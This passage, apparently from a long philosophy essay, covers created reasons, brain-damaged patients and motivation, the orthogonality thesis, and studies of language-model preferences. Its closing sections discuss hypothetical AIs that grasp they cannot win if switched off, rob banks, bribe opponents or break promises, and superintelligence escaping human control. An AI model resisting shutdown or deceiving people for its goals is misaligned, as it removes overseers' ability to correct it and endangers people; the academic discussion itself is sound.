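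The reply works only if given reasons rule out the commitments we expect them to rule out. If all given reasons come from desires, the ideally coherent Caligula has no given reason against torture and could commit himself to it. Chang favours the view that given reasons come from facts about value, which would rule this out. She therefore has to accept much of what Parfit believed about reasons before she can safely add that we have the power to create them.

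Chang's 2020 paper makes the reply harder to state. In it she says that people can create reasons only when no scale of units measures what matters in the choice. (This is all she means by "incommensurable", so one of two incommensurable options can still be better.) Suppose someone can save either five people or one. If only the number of lives matters, the reasons can be measured in units, and the person can't create a new one by making a commitment. If moral goodness is what matters, the person can, even though the reasons for saving the five may be stronger. This condition by itself wouldn't stop the murderer from creating a reason, since no scale of units measures the wrongness of killing an uncle. To exclude his case, Chang also needs the earlier claim that created reasons can't make up for weaker given ones.

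### Are created reasons arbitrary?

Chang says creating a reason is not guided by reasons, and is "just something you do". This avoids a regress. If the nurse needed a reason to commit herself to the training, it would have to be a created one, because her given reasons don't favour that commitment over the alternative. Creating it would then require an earlier commitment, which would need its own reason. But if no reason guides her commitment, it seems she might as well have tossed a coin.

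In the 2021 paper, Chang sets the full objection aside, saying that she has answered it elsewhere and that people can't create reasons willy-nilly. The nurse's sister may call the commitment imprudent or silly, meaning that she wouldn't have made it herself, but Chang denies that there is any neutral standpoint from which it could be a mistake. She also thinks that commitments, unlike coin tosses, gradually form a person's *rational identity*, so that one student becomes a nerd and another a party animal, each with good reason to live as he does.

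This is a real difference, but it concerns what happens after the commitment. Before the nurse committed herself, nothing favoured the training over her mother, and the sister can now ask why she committed herself to the training rather than to her mother. Chang's answer is close to Scotus's, that the will simply determines itself. Bridges's argument might make that answer acceptable, because not every question of the form "why this rather than that?" needs an answer. But if Chang relies on that argument, she can less easily complain that passivists leave the student's choice of situation unexplained.

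It also seems that a person could cancel a created reason whenever it became inconvenient. In *Three Dogmas*, Chang replies that given reasons can disappear too. Someone with a passion for philosophy who develops long-term depression may lose her desire to do philosophy, the work may become bad for her, and she may be unable to keep up her commitment, so that reasons from all three sources disappear. People can also change their desires on purpose, though only indirectly. Chang argues that if a pill could remove a desire instantly, we wouldn't conclude that desires had never given anyone binding reasons.

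Chang is right that a reason can bind someone without being permanent, but her reply doesn't help Sam much. If his resolution to have no more than two drinks gave him a created reason to stop, he could cancel that reason just when he needed it, as he reached for the third, and he would be left with only his given reasons.

The depression example also raises a doubt about whether people control their commitments. If illness can make a commitment impossible to keep up, commitments seem like love as Frankfurt describes it, which nobody can start or stop by deciding to. Chang can reply that people control their arms even though paralysis can take that control away. But many healthy people who try to commit to a career find that they can't, and she would have to say either that they haven't really willed it or that something prevented them.

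### Vagueness instead of a special power

Elson thinks that incommensurability shows much less about agency than Raz and Chang suppose. He focuses on an argument from Chang's 2009 paper. People often keep deliberating after concluding that neither option is better, and this seems rational, whereas it would be silly to keep comparing two equally good options. Chang suggests that people who keep deliberating in this way are creating reasons rather than discovering them.

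Elson replies that it can be rational to keep deliberating even when one option is plainly better. After finding what seemed to be the best travel insurance, he kept searching, then bought that policy, more confident that he wasn't wasting money. He also imagines a prisoner who must wait an hour before trying to escape. The prisoner is certain that hitting the guard with a flowerpot would work better than locking him in a bathroom, but he may still sensibly go over the choice while he waits. But nobody should spend long choosing between a bigger bunch of bananas and a less bruised one, even if they are incommensurable. Whether to keep deliberating depends on the likely benefits, which include reassurance and planning, and the likely drawbacks.

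These examples seriously weaken the argument from deliberation, but they don't affect Chang's complaint about the random machine, which doesn't depend on how long anyone deliberates.

Elson's own account starts from vague words. No exact height separates tall men from the rest, and "he is tall" is neither true nor false of some men. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that the city post is better than staying. She could weigh money and training against being near her mother in several exact ways, and nothing makes one of them the correct one. The city post is better on some of these weightings, and staying is better on others. An extra £200 might change the result on a few of them but not all, which explains why the small improvement doesn't settle the choice.

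On this account, people still aim to do what they have most reason to do, as the rationalist conception requires, but it is often indeterminate what that is. Elson thinks the nurse may take either job, because no one could correctly tell her that she ought to have taken the other.

She still has to choose a job, even though the ranking is indeterminate. Elson compares such choices to picking out the shortest tall man in a crowded room. People may hesitate, but they eventually pick someone arbitrarily. He therefore agrees with Raz that reasons often don't select the action, but disagrees about whether this shows anything special about the will. His view explains why reasons don't settle the choice, but not what does. That could be a mood, a habit, chance, or a commitment of the kind Chang describes.

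### How much of an agent's values could the will settle?

Neither Raz nor Chang thinks a person can make something worthwhile merely by choosing it. For Raz, reasons determine which careers and ways of life are eligible, and the will selects among them. If attachments make that selection, then desire rather than a separate power decides which worthwhile ends the nurse pursues.

Chang leaves more to the will, because she thinks a commitment changes what a person has most reason to do. Of two women with the same talents, desires and opportunities, one could become a devoted nurse and the other a devoted sailor, and each could be right that she has most reason to live as she does. Chang thinks very few choices involve goods that can be measured in units, so people could shape much of their lives this way. But nursing and sailing were both worth pursuing before either woman committed herself.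 Given reasons would determine which ends each woman has some reason to pursue, and her will would settle how much weight she gives them.

Elson describes a more limited kind of control for those who think that all reasons come from desires. The nurse could spend her weekends in the city, hoping to grow to love it, or see a therapist to strengthen her wish to go. If her desires changed, her reasons would change too. But she can't be sure of the result, because a person who moves somewhere for a better life may come to like the place or to hate the commute.

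## What happens when drive or judgement is damaged and the other remains?

The nurse can spend her weekends in the city to change what she wants, but only if she gets herself onto the train. Some people with brain damage understand what there is to do and physically can do it, but don't start. Others act readily and ruin their lives, although they can explain what a sensible person would do. Philosophers have used both kinds of patient as evidence about whether judgement can move people without desire, a question that invented cases like the depressed gardener left open.

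If an injury removes one capacity and spares another, the second can exist without the first, at least in an adult who used to have both. The evidence that the two are separate is stronger if another patient shows the reverse pattern, because one capacity being more fragile can't explain both cases. Neuropsychologists call this pair of patterns a *double dissociation*. It doesn't show which capacity is the essence of agency. Similarly, a car with a dead engine and a car with broken steering show that engines and steering are different things, but not which of them makes something a car.

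### Patients who act only when prompted

In the early 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described a man who became almost completely inactive after a reaction to a wasp sting. He wasn't paralysed and his intelligence seemed intact. Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984), in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*, reported three such patients with toxic brain damage. Scans showed lesions on both sides of the brain in the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures, mainly in the globus pallidus. The patients had normal intellectual capacities and little or no difficulty in moving, and their inertia lifted when somebody stimulated them.

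In 1989, Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients who had lost their drive but kept their intellectual function. The lesions seemed confined to the lentiform nuclei, which include the globus pallidus, although two patients also had general brain shrinkage. Scans of seven patients showed reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex, so a small deep lesion may disturb regions far from it. In *Auto-Activation Deficit* (2001), Laplane and Dubois gave the syndrome the name many neurologists now use, and wrote that patients typically say their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them.

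*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) retells the case of a 19-year-old woman with carbon monoxide poisoning. Her parents left her on a village bench one morning to rest before going home, and found her still there after sunset. Another time, she got badly sunburnt on a beach because she stayed where she was lying as the shade of her umbrella moved away.

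One of Habib's own patients was a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After small strokes in both caudate nuclei, another part of the basal ganglia, he would sit silently in front of his neurologist until he was asked a question, which he answered briefly and well. When asked what he had been thinking about, he always answered "nothing". He showed no sign of sadness or boredom in seven years. His memory and concentration were normal, but he did very badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which a person is told whether each card is in the right pile and has to work out the hidden rule. He hadn't found the first rule after 50 attempts.

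That result calls for caution about the claim that these patients lose their drive but keep their intellect. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* notes that the syndrome often comes with problems in planning and mental control, though some patients have none. Damage to these structures also does not reliably cause the syndrome. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, a survey of 240 published cases, found abulia, a similar loss of initiative, in 28 per cent of patients with caudate lesions and only 10 per cent of those with lentiform lesions.

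### What have these patients lost?

Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois, in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* (2006), define apathy as a reduction in voluntary, goal-directed behaviour and distinguish three causes. A patient may fail to connect emotional signals with what he is doing, may be unable to work out a plan, or may be unable to start thoughts and actions by himself. They call the third auto-activation deficit and consider it the most severe.

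*Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) suggests that failing to start and failing to connect may be hard to separate. The study compared 13 patients with auto-activation deficit and 13 unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease. In one task, participants squeezed a handgrip as hard as they were told to. In the other, they won more money the harder they squeezed, and the amount at stake varied. The two groups followed instructions equally well, and the sums on offer caused similar small changes in their sweating. But the patients with auto-activation deficit, unlike those with Parkinson's, didn't squeeze harder when more money was at stake.

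So these patients reacted to the larger sum but didn't work harder for it. If a desire is a disposition to act, as Smith thinks, they had lost their desire for the money, or something was blocking it. If a desire is an emotional response to a prospect, they seem to have kept their desire. We can't use the experiment to determine which of these is really desire, because it shows that the two can separate, though they usually occur together and we call both desire.

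*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a 41-year-old man, KD, whose strokes had damaged the globus pallidus on both sides. His IQ was in the normal range and he wasn't depressed, but he had lost his job and hadn't bothered to claim unemployment benefit. In one test, he was paid to look at a target as soon as a light turned green, and the longer he took, the less he earned. An eye movement takes about a fifth of a second to prepare, so anyone who wanted the highest pay had to start before the light changed and risk a 10p fine. Healthy volunteers responded early on 42 per cent of trials, and KD on 8 per cent.

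The fines could have made KD cautious, but a second test had none. Only targets on one side earned money. Volunteers moved their eyes about 13 milliseconds faster towards the paying side, while KD showed almost no difference. An hour after a dose of levodopa, which the body turns into the chemical messenger dopamine, he was 27 milliseconds faster towards the paying side. The difference faded when he stopped treatment and returned when he took ropinirole, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors. On ropinirole he became more talkative and found a job. He was a single patient, and the researchers didn't compare his drugs with a placebo, but practice alone can't easily explain an effect that disappeared and came back.

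The Humean theory of motivation fits KD's recovery well, because nobody gave him a new argument for working. But KD had lost interest in almost everything, so a rationalist can reply, as with the depressed gardener, that the drugs restored a general condition that judgements need, not a particular desire.

The professor's account gives the rationalist some evidence. He told Habib, "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm", and said that he ate only on principle. Taken at face value, this means his judgement that he ought to eat made him eat when his appetite didn't. A Humean can reply that he still had a faint desire to do what he ought, but would again be inferring the desire from the action, and the professor's description counts against any desire he could feel.

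The patients in these cases stop thinking as well as acting unless someone asks them a question, so their intellect doesn't keep working normally without drive. Henry of Ghent said that the will sets the intellect to work, and their empty minds fit the idea that thinking needs something to start it. But what they lack seems closer to a drive than to a free power of choice. An intellectualist can add that a spoken question prompts a patient to respond only because he understands it.

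### Wanting without liking

If the skin responses in Schmidt's experiment reflect how attractive the money seemed, the patients resemble some rats that the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has studied since the 1980s. To measure whether a rat likes a taste without relying on how much it eats, Berridge and his colleagues count its reactions on slowed-down video. A rat licks its lips when a sweet solution enters its mouth, and gapes and shakes its head when a bitter one does. Human babies make similar faces.

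Berridge and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that were thought to produce pleasure. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube-feeding, but they still licked their lips at sugar as often as before. In another experiment, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly but did not increase their signs of liking the food. Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting" rather than liking. He uses quotation marks to distinguish this pull towards something, often set off by a cue, from a considered desire such as the nurse's wish for training.

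Wanting can also arise without any pleasant memory. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a lever would appear just before a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learnt to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies short of salt, a state they had never been in. When the lever next appeared, with no salt water, the rats went straight up to it and nibbled it, even though they had only ever found the salt water disgusting.

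Hume thought that a person is drawn to something when she expects pleasure from it. The rats' experience gave them no grounds to expect pleasure, so their behaviour suggests that a drive can come directly from the state of the body. A salt-starved rat might have an inborn expectation that salt will taste good, but the experiment doesn't require it to have one.

Richard Holton and Berridge have applied the distinction to addiction. They argue that drugs can make the wanting system overreact to cues, so that a man feels pulled towards a drug he no longer enjoys and doesn't think worth taking. On this account, his craving is like that of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and neither his judgement nor his pleasure controls its cause. He can still sometimes resist, since a strong pull need not be irresistible.

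Researchers still disagree about what dopamine does. It also helps animals learn which actions bring rewards, and Adam and colleagues cite evidence that rats whose dopamine system has been disrupted choose food that takes less effort to get. Perhaps such rats want the better food as much as ever but won't work for it. Wanting would still be separate from liking, because the rats' reactions to sugar stay normal either way. But "wanting" would then cover both being attracted to something and being willing to work for it, and KD's tests can't show which of these he had lost.

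### E.V.R.'s good advice and bad decisions

The patient known as E.V.R. had no trouble starting tasks. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe him as prudent and responsible until he was 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes.

In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described what happened to E.V.R. afterwards. He put his savings into a business with a man of doubtful reputation, despite warnings, and went bankrupt. He lost several jobs and two marriages. He could take hours to choose a restaurant, comparing the menus, seating plans and atmosphere of each without reaching a decision. These changes remained stable for eight years. He scored in the superior range on intelligence tests and his other neurological examinations were normal, so some of the people who assessed him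 thought he was malingering.

Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later gave him tests of social and moral reasoning. He could suggest several ways to deal with an awkward situation, predict what would happen next, and discuss moral dilemmas at least as well as most adults. Damasio also reports that a patient he calls Elliot, usually taken to be E.V.R., once listed sensible options and then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

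That remark makes it hard to say that E.V.R.'s judgement was intact and only his motivation had failed. Practical reason includes concluding which option to take, as well as listing the options and predicting their effects. E.V.R. may have had too little feeling to settle his choices, or he may have been unable to weigh considerations. An intellectualist would count the second problem as damage to the intellect.

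### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa introduced a card game in 1994 to reproduce such patients' failures in the laboratory. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over one card at a time from any of four decks, without knowing that the game will end after 100 cards. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some.

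| Deck | Win per card | Losses in every ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | $250 lost |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | $250 lost |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | $250 gained |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | $250 gained |

Healthy players tried all the decks and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept going back to A and B and lost money.

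In 1997 the Iowa group measured skin responses in ten healthy players and six patients, and stopped the game at intervals to ask what they thought was going on. Before the healthy players could say which decks were risky, they began to sweat slightly when about to choose from a bad deck, and moved towards the good ones. The patients never showed these anticipatory responses. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly. Damasio's explanation, the *somatic marker hypothesis*, is that bodily signals from past experience help steer people away from bad options, and that patients like E.V.R. no longer receive these signals.

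The claim that the healthy players chose well before they knew why was based on their answers to open questions, such as what they felt about the game. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task with healthy players and asked more precise questions, such as how they would rate each deck on a numerical scale and how much they expected to win or lose from it. When players chose well, they could nearly always report enough knowledge to explain the choice. Often they knew which decks were best before they chose them consistently.

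Maia and McClelland's result removes the main evidence that bodily signals guide healthy players before conscious knowledge does. Bechara and his colleagues replied in 2005 that their hypothesis had never required the signals to be unconscious, and that the patients who knew which decks were bad but chose them anyway still needed explaining. Maia and McClelland tested no patients, so their study doesn't affect that finding, which rests on three people.

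Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered another explanation of the patients' losses in 2005. In the original game, the first few cards of decks A and B bring large wins and no losses, so players learn to prefer those decks and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy players. This suggests that the patients have trouble dropping a preference that has become unprofitable, rather than being generally blind to the future. Healthy players are also not a very reliable standard for comparison. In 2013, Helen Steingroever and her colleagues reviewed many experiments and found that healthy players' choices vary widely, and that many prefer deck B, where losses are rare but very large.

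The game therefore gives weak support to a sharp distinction between knowing and choosing. Cohen (1999), summarising clinical experience with damage to this region, says that patients are rationally aware of likely bad outcomes but remain insensitive to them when they decide. However, a person can know that a deck loses money overall and still be slow to use that knowledge when choosing the next card, much as Aristotle's drunk man has knowledge he isn't using.

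### Roskies on moral judgement without motivation

In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies used patients like E.V.R. to argue against the view that a moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it:

1. If moral judgements necessarily motivate, anyone who sincerely judges that he ought to do something is at least slightly motivated to do it.
2. Patients with ventromedial damage sincerely make such judgements.
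3. Sometimes these patients have no motivation to act on them.
4. Therefore, moral judgements do not necessarily motivate.

Roskies supported the second premise with the patients' normal scores on tests of moral reasoning and their ordinary use of moral words. She supported the third with their behaviour and their missing skin responses to emotionally charged pictures. Her opponents could weaken their view to say that moral judgement motivates only rational people. Roskies thinks this becomes trivial if being rational just means being moved by one's judgements.

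The second premise is open to doubt because the tests mostly ask what someone in a story should do. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argued in 2008 that the view Roskies attacks is about a person's judgement of what *she* ought to do now, in her own situation. A patient might discuss a story about a broken promise very well and yet never conclude, when the time comes, that he ought to keep his own. Elliot's remark fits this. There is also evidence that the patients' moral judgements are somewhat unusual. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and his colleagues found that six patients with ventromedial damage were much more willing than other people to approve of personally harming one individual to save several. Roskies can reply that these are still moral judgements, and that most of what the patients believe about right and wrong is what they believed before they were ill.

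Her third premise seems weaker. Someone who breaks a promise may have been motivated to keep it, but more strongly motivated to do something else. The missing skin responses are meant to rule this out, but skin responses don't measure motivation very directly. Patients in Schmidt's experiment had normal skin responses to money but made no extra effort for it, so the response can occur without the motivation. That doesn't prove that motivation can occur without the response, but it makes missing responses poor evidence that patients who lack them have no motive at all.

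The professor with the damaged caudate nuclei might support Roskies's argument better than E.V.R. does, since he clearly had little motivation. But he said that he did things because he ought to, which is what her opponents would predict. She needs someone who judges that he ought to do a particular thing and can do it, but has no inclination to do it. None of these patients clearly fits that description.

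### Strawson's Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson imagines such beings in *Mental Reality* (1994). The Weather Watchers are rooted to the ground and can't move. They have sensations, thoughts and feelings, and care a great deal about the weather, hoping for sun and feeling disappointed by rain. Unlike paralysed people, who may try to move and fail, they have no disposition to act or even to try.

Strawson uses the Weather Watchers against the idea that having a mind consists in being disposed to behave in certain ways. If they are possible, a desire need not be a disposition to act, contrary to Smith's definition. Smith could reply that they only have wishes, or that a Weather Watcher who truly wanted sun would try to bring it about if it could. Strawson has stipulated that it wouldn't, so the dispute is about whether that stipulation makes sense. Their disappointment gives him some support,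 because a creature that looks forward to sunshine and is miserable when it rains seems to want sunshine, even if it wouldn't act to get it when it could.

If a rational agent is a being that can act for reasons, the Weather Watchers aren't agents, although they have both judgement and desire. Someone might object that thinking is something they do. A Weather Watcher that turned its attention from one cloud to another because it wanted to know whether rain was coming would be acting for a reason, even if nothing outside its mind changed. To rule this out, Strawson has to add that the Weather Watchers never direct their thoughts, which just occur to them.

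A voluntarist might say that Weather Watchers lack a will, and that judgement and desire without one don't make an agent. But a Humean can explain what is missing without a separate power of choice, because Weather Watchers may lack only a connection between what they want and anything they could do. The woman on the village bench looked much like a Weather Watcher all day, but unlike one, she could have got up and walked home if someone had asked her to.

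## Does greater reasoning ability settle what an artificial agent wants?

The patients with brain damage had all been ordinary people first, so their reasoning and their values had developed together. An engineer could in principle build a reasoner without that history. Anselm's thought experiment allowed for two angels with equally good intellects, one able to want only happiness and the other only justice, and two machines might likewise reason equally well but want different things. If we made an artificial agent much better at reasoning, it might come to want particular things, or it might keep the goals its makers gave it.

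### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. One agent might want only to count the grains of sand on an island, and another only to make paperclips, and both could plan better than any human. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to become less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

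In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish weak and strong versions of the orthogonality thesis. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and a utility function describes numerically what an agent cares about.) The weak version is that for nearly every pairing of an intelligence level with a goal, there is some environment in which an agent could have both. The strong version is that nearly every pairing is possible in every environment.

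Even the strong thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers wrongly infer from this which machines people are likely to build, and so exaggerate the chance of a hostile one. Bostrom himself notes that the thesis doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He takes no position on whether Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays is irrational, because the man could be an excellent planner either way. A Kantian can therefore accept the thesis and say that the paperclip maker is intelligent but not fully rational. The thesis requires only that skill in finding means doesn't bring particular ends with it. Sam, for example, used this skill well in planning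 a trip to buy wine he thought he shouldn't drink.

### Does the thesis need Hume?

Someone might object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would learn what is good, and that this belief would move it. If Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate, the objection fails. Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong, for any of three reasons:

- The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do.
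- Great intelligence might not include acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- The system might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, and yet pursue a goal effectively.

The appeal to overriding desires works if moral beliefs motivate only weakly. If fully understanding a moral truth moves an agent irresistibly, the appeal fails, and Bostrom has to assume that the agent doesn't fully understand the truth or that its mind is alien. *The domain of orthogonality*, an online essay, argues that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they would rule out a large part of the graph of intelligence against goals. Bostrom's answer is that a superb planner might lack some faculty needed to grasp those truths. This saves some pairings of intelligence and goals, but how many depends on what else the faculty does. An agent that plans around human beings has to predict what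 will hurt them and what they will resent. If the ability to predict these things is all it takes to grasp that cruelty is wrong, a machine without the faculty would also be a poor planner.

### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

The thesis matters outside philosophy because people use it to argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument:

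1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and human beings would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses a risk of human extinction.

They think each premise is true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Machines would escape human control if they had *general* intelligence, meaning the whole range of human cognitive abilities at a much higher level. An agent's goals can vary freely only if its intelligence is *instrumental*, meaning that it can find ways to reach a goal but never examines the goal itself. People with general intelligence examine their goals and sometimes revise them, so a machine that far exceeded them should be able to do so too.

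Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary machine that wants only to win at Go. To be dangerous, it has to realise things about the world outside the game, such as that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But it is never supposed to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, since a machine that can work out what is relevant to its situation should also be able to see that reflecting on its goals is relevant.

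They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. This comparison helps their argument less than they suppose, because the general who gives up a battle still wants to win the war. Her flexibility shows an unusually good grasp of means. She would illustrate reflection on final ends only if she asked whether the war was worth winning.

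### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the argument requires only instrumental intelligence. He accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but asks what standard it would use to judge them. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It still has its original goal, so it judges each option by how many paperclips would result, and in most situations it keeps that goal.

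He argues similarly that the Go player can consider whether killing everyone would be bad, just as it can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", killing everyone isn't bad when the number of wins stays the same, and a clever machine won't falsely believe that it is.

Müller and Cannon would object to that definition of "bad", because a person who wonders whether her goals are bad isn't wondering whether they frustrate her goals. Häggström acknowledges that his reasoning would mostly fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and anyone who learned them had to act on them. He doubts that all three are true. He also admits that his argument is slightly circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal like making paperclips, which is part of what he is defending.

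Watson remarks that people can reject one value only by relying on others, which helps to explain why the two sides find different things obvious. The nurse can criticise her ambition because she also loves her mother. A machine with a single goal would have no basis for criticising it, unless reflection itself supplied a standard, as Kant thought. Müller and Cannon cite human revision of goals as evidence, but people may revise their goals because they have many of them, not because they are intelligent. The human case therefore gives us little reason to expect the paperclip maker to revise its goal, but more reason to expect revision from a machine with mixed and conflicting values.

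Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI risk, with a way of picturing the positions in between, in which an agent's goals move over time through a space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goals could settle almost anywhere. If objective morality compels every intelligent agent, they can settle in only one place. There could also be several places where goals settle, with the agent's starting goals determining which one they reach.

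### When an agent has reason to change its own goals

Miller and colleagues describe agents that give up a final goal for the sake of that same goal. Suppose the paperclip maker needs Alice's help and promises to reward her. Once she has helped, rewarding her would waste resources, so the machine would break its promise. Alice foresees this and doesn't help. If the machine could rewrite itself so that it really disliked breaking promises, and let her see that it had, she would help, and there would be more paperclips than if it had kept its old goal intact.

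An agent has reason to change its goals mainly when it expects the change to serve its original goals better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can see at least part of what it wants. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it therefore has no reason to do so. One with a few strong rivals would change its goals somewhat. Among many equally matched competitors, agents might have to keep trading away their original goals until they all wanted nearly the same thing.

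These cases count against the strong thesis, since whether an agent keeps its goal depends on both its intelligence and its surroundings. They are consistent with the weak thesis, because the dominant agent can go on making paperclips. They also show a way for reasoning to produce a final end that neither Hume nor Kant considered. The machine reasons only about means, yet it comes to care about its promises for their own sake without ever concluding that they are worth keeping for their own sake. In a different environment, the same reasoning would have given it a desire for revenge.

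### Could anything be intelligent without values?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues against separating intelligence from values. Living things must stay alive, and evolution has given them internal mechanisms that reject dangerous options in advance. An animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Its disgust is a value, but it also works as a prediction that the berry would make the animal ill. Heylighen concludes that knowledge and values evolved together and that perception already picks out what matters to the organism.

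Heylighen then argues that any intelligence in the real world needs such filters. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game could unfold in roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Outside chess, there is no limit on what could happen next. An agent that tried to check every sequence of events against its goal would never act, so any agent has to ignore most of them from the start. Heylighen thinks a paperclip maker that considered only paperclips would face this problem in an extreme form.

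This is a good argument against an agent that calculates everything from a single formula, but it doesn't show that the filters must include any concern for people. A chess program also ignores most sequences of moves, and it looks for strong positions. An agent built to make paperclips would need a sense of what is relevant to making them, which it could learn from experience, as a chess program learns from games. Evolution tied human intelligence to hunger, fear and affection, but an agent that needs shortcuts doesn't need those particular values.

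Heylighen argues separately that *language models*, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pick up human values together with human knowledge. They learn to predict how a text will continue by imitating billions of human documents, and most authors write things their readers find morally acceptable. A model asked to design a paperclip factory won't find using human flesh a plausible next step. This may well be a reason to expect such models to have mostly familiar values, but it concerns only one way of building an agent, so it doesn't affect Bostrom's claim about possible agents.

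### Do more capable models have more coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out whether language models have values of their own. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and the models had to say which outcome they preferred. The outcomes they tested included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, then fitted a formula that gives every outcome *x* an average utility μ and a spread σ:

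P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Here Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages are far apart compared with the spreads, the model should nearly always choose the outcome with the higher average. The formula fits badly when preferences go in circles, for example when a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent, and it fell as models did better on a standard test of knowledge.

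Later work confirmed that such rankings predict further choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings for seven newer models on religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the rankings predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used to fit them.

But an agent can rank a fixed list consistently and still lack coherent values. The nurse might put ten jobs in a consistent order, then move one down when it adds a better pension. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested for mistakes like this. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between every version and 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. The table gives the percentage of seven-step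 sequences in which the model's preference never dipped, for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3 | 58.6 |

The largest model was less coherent than the middle one, and the smallest was more coherent with reasoning than either of the others was without it. The test is strict, because one small dip makes a whole sequence fail. It also relies on another model, GPT-5.5, to confirm that each version is better than the last, so some failures may be disagreements with GPT-5.5. Neither the strictness nor the reliance on GPT-5.5 easily explains why the same model improved so much when it reasoned first, although the researchers also changed the wording of the prompt in that condition.

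Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, wanted models' choices to have consequences, so they let 20 models from ten companies choose between tasks and then had each model start on the task it had picked. As Mazeika and colleagues also found, circular preferences became rarer as capability rose. This seems to conflict with the results of Ajayi and colleagues, but the tests measure different things. A capable model may rank the options it is given more consistently than a weak one without being any better at extending that ranking to improved versions of them.

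Knowing that a more capable model is coherent would not show what it wants, because coherence concerns how an agent's preferences fit together. A machine that cared only about paperclips could be perfectly coherent.

### Do capable models want the same things?

Wang and colleagues also found that models were more inclined to pick the short version of a tedious task, such as alphabetizing words, than of a creative one, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome. They also tended to favour explaining concepts, avoid making ethical judgements, and choose scientific and technical work over real estate tasks. Their rankings of question types were very similar, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

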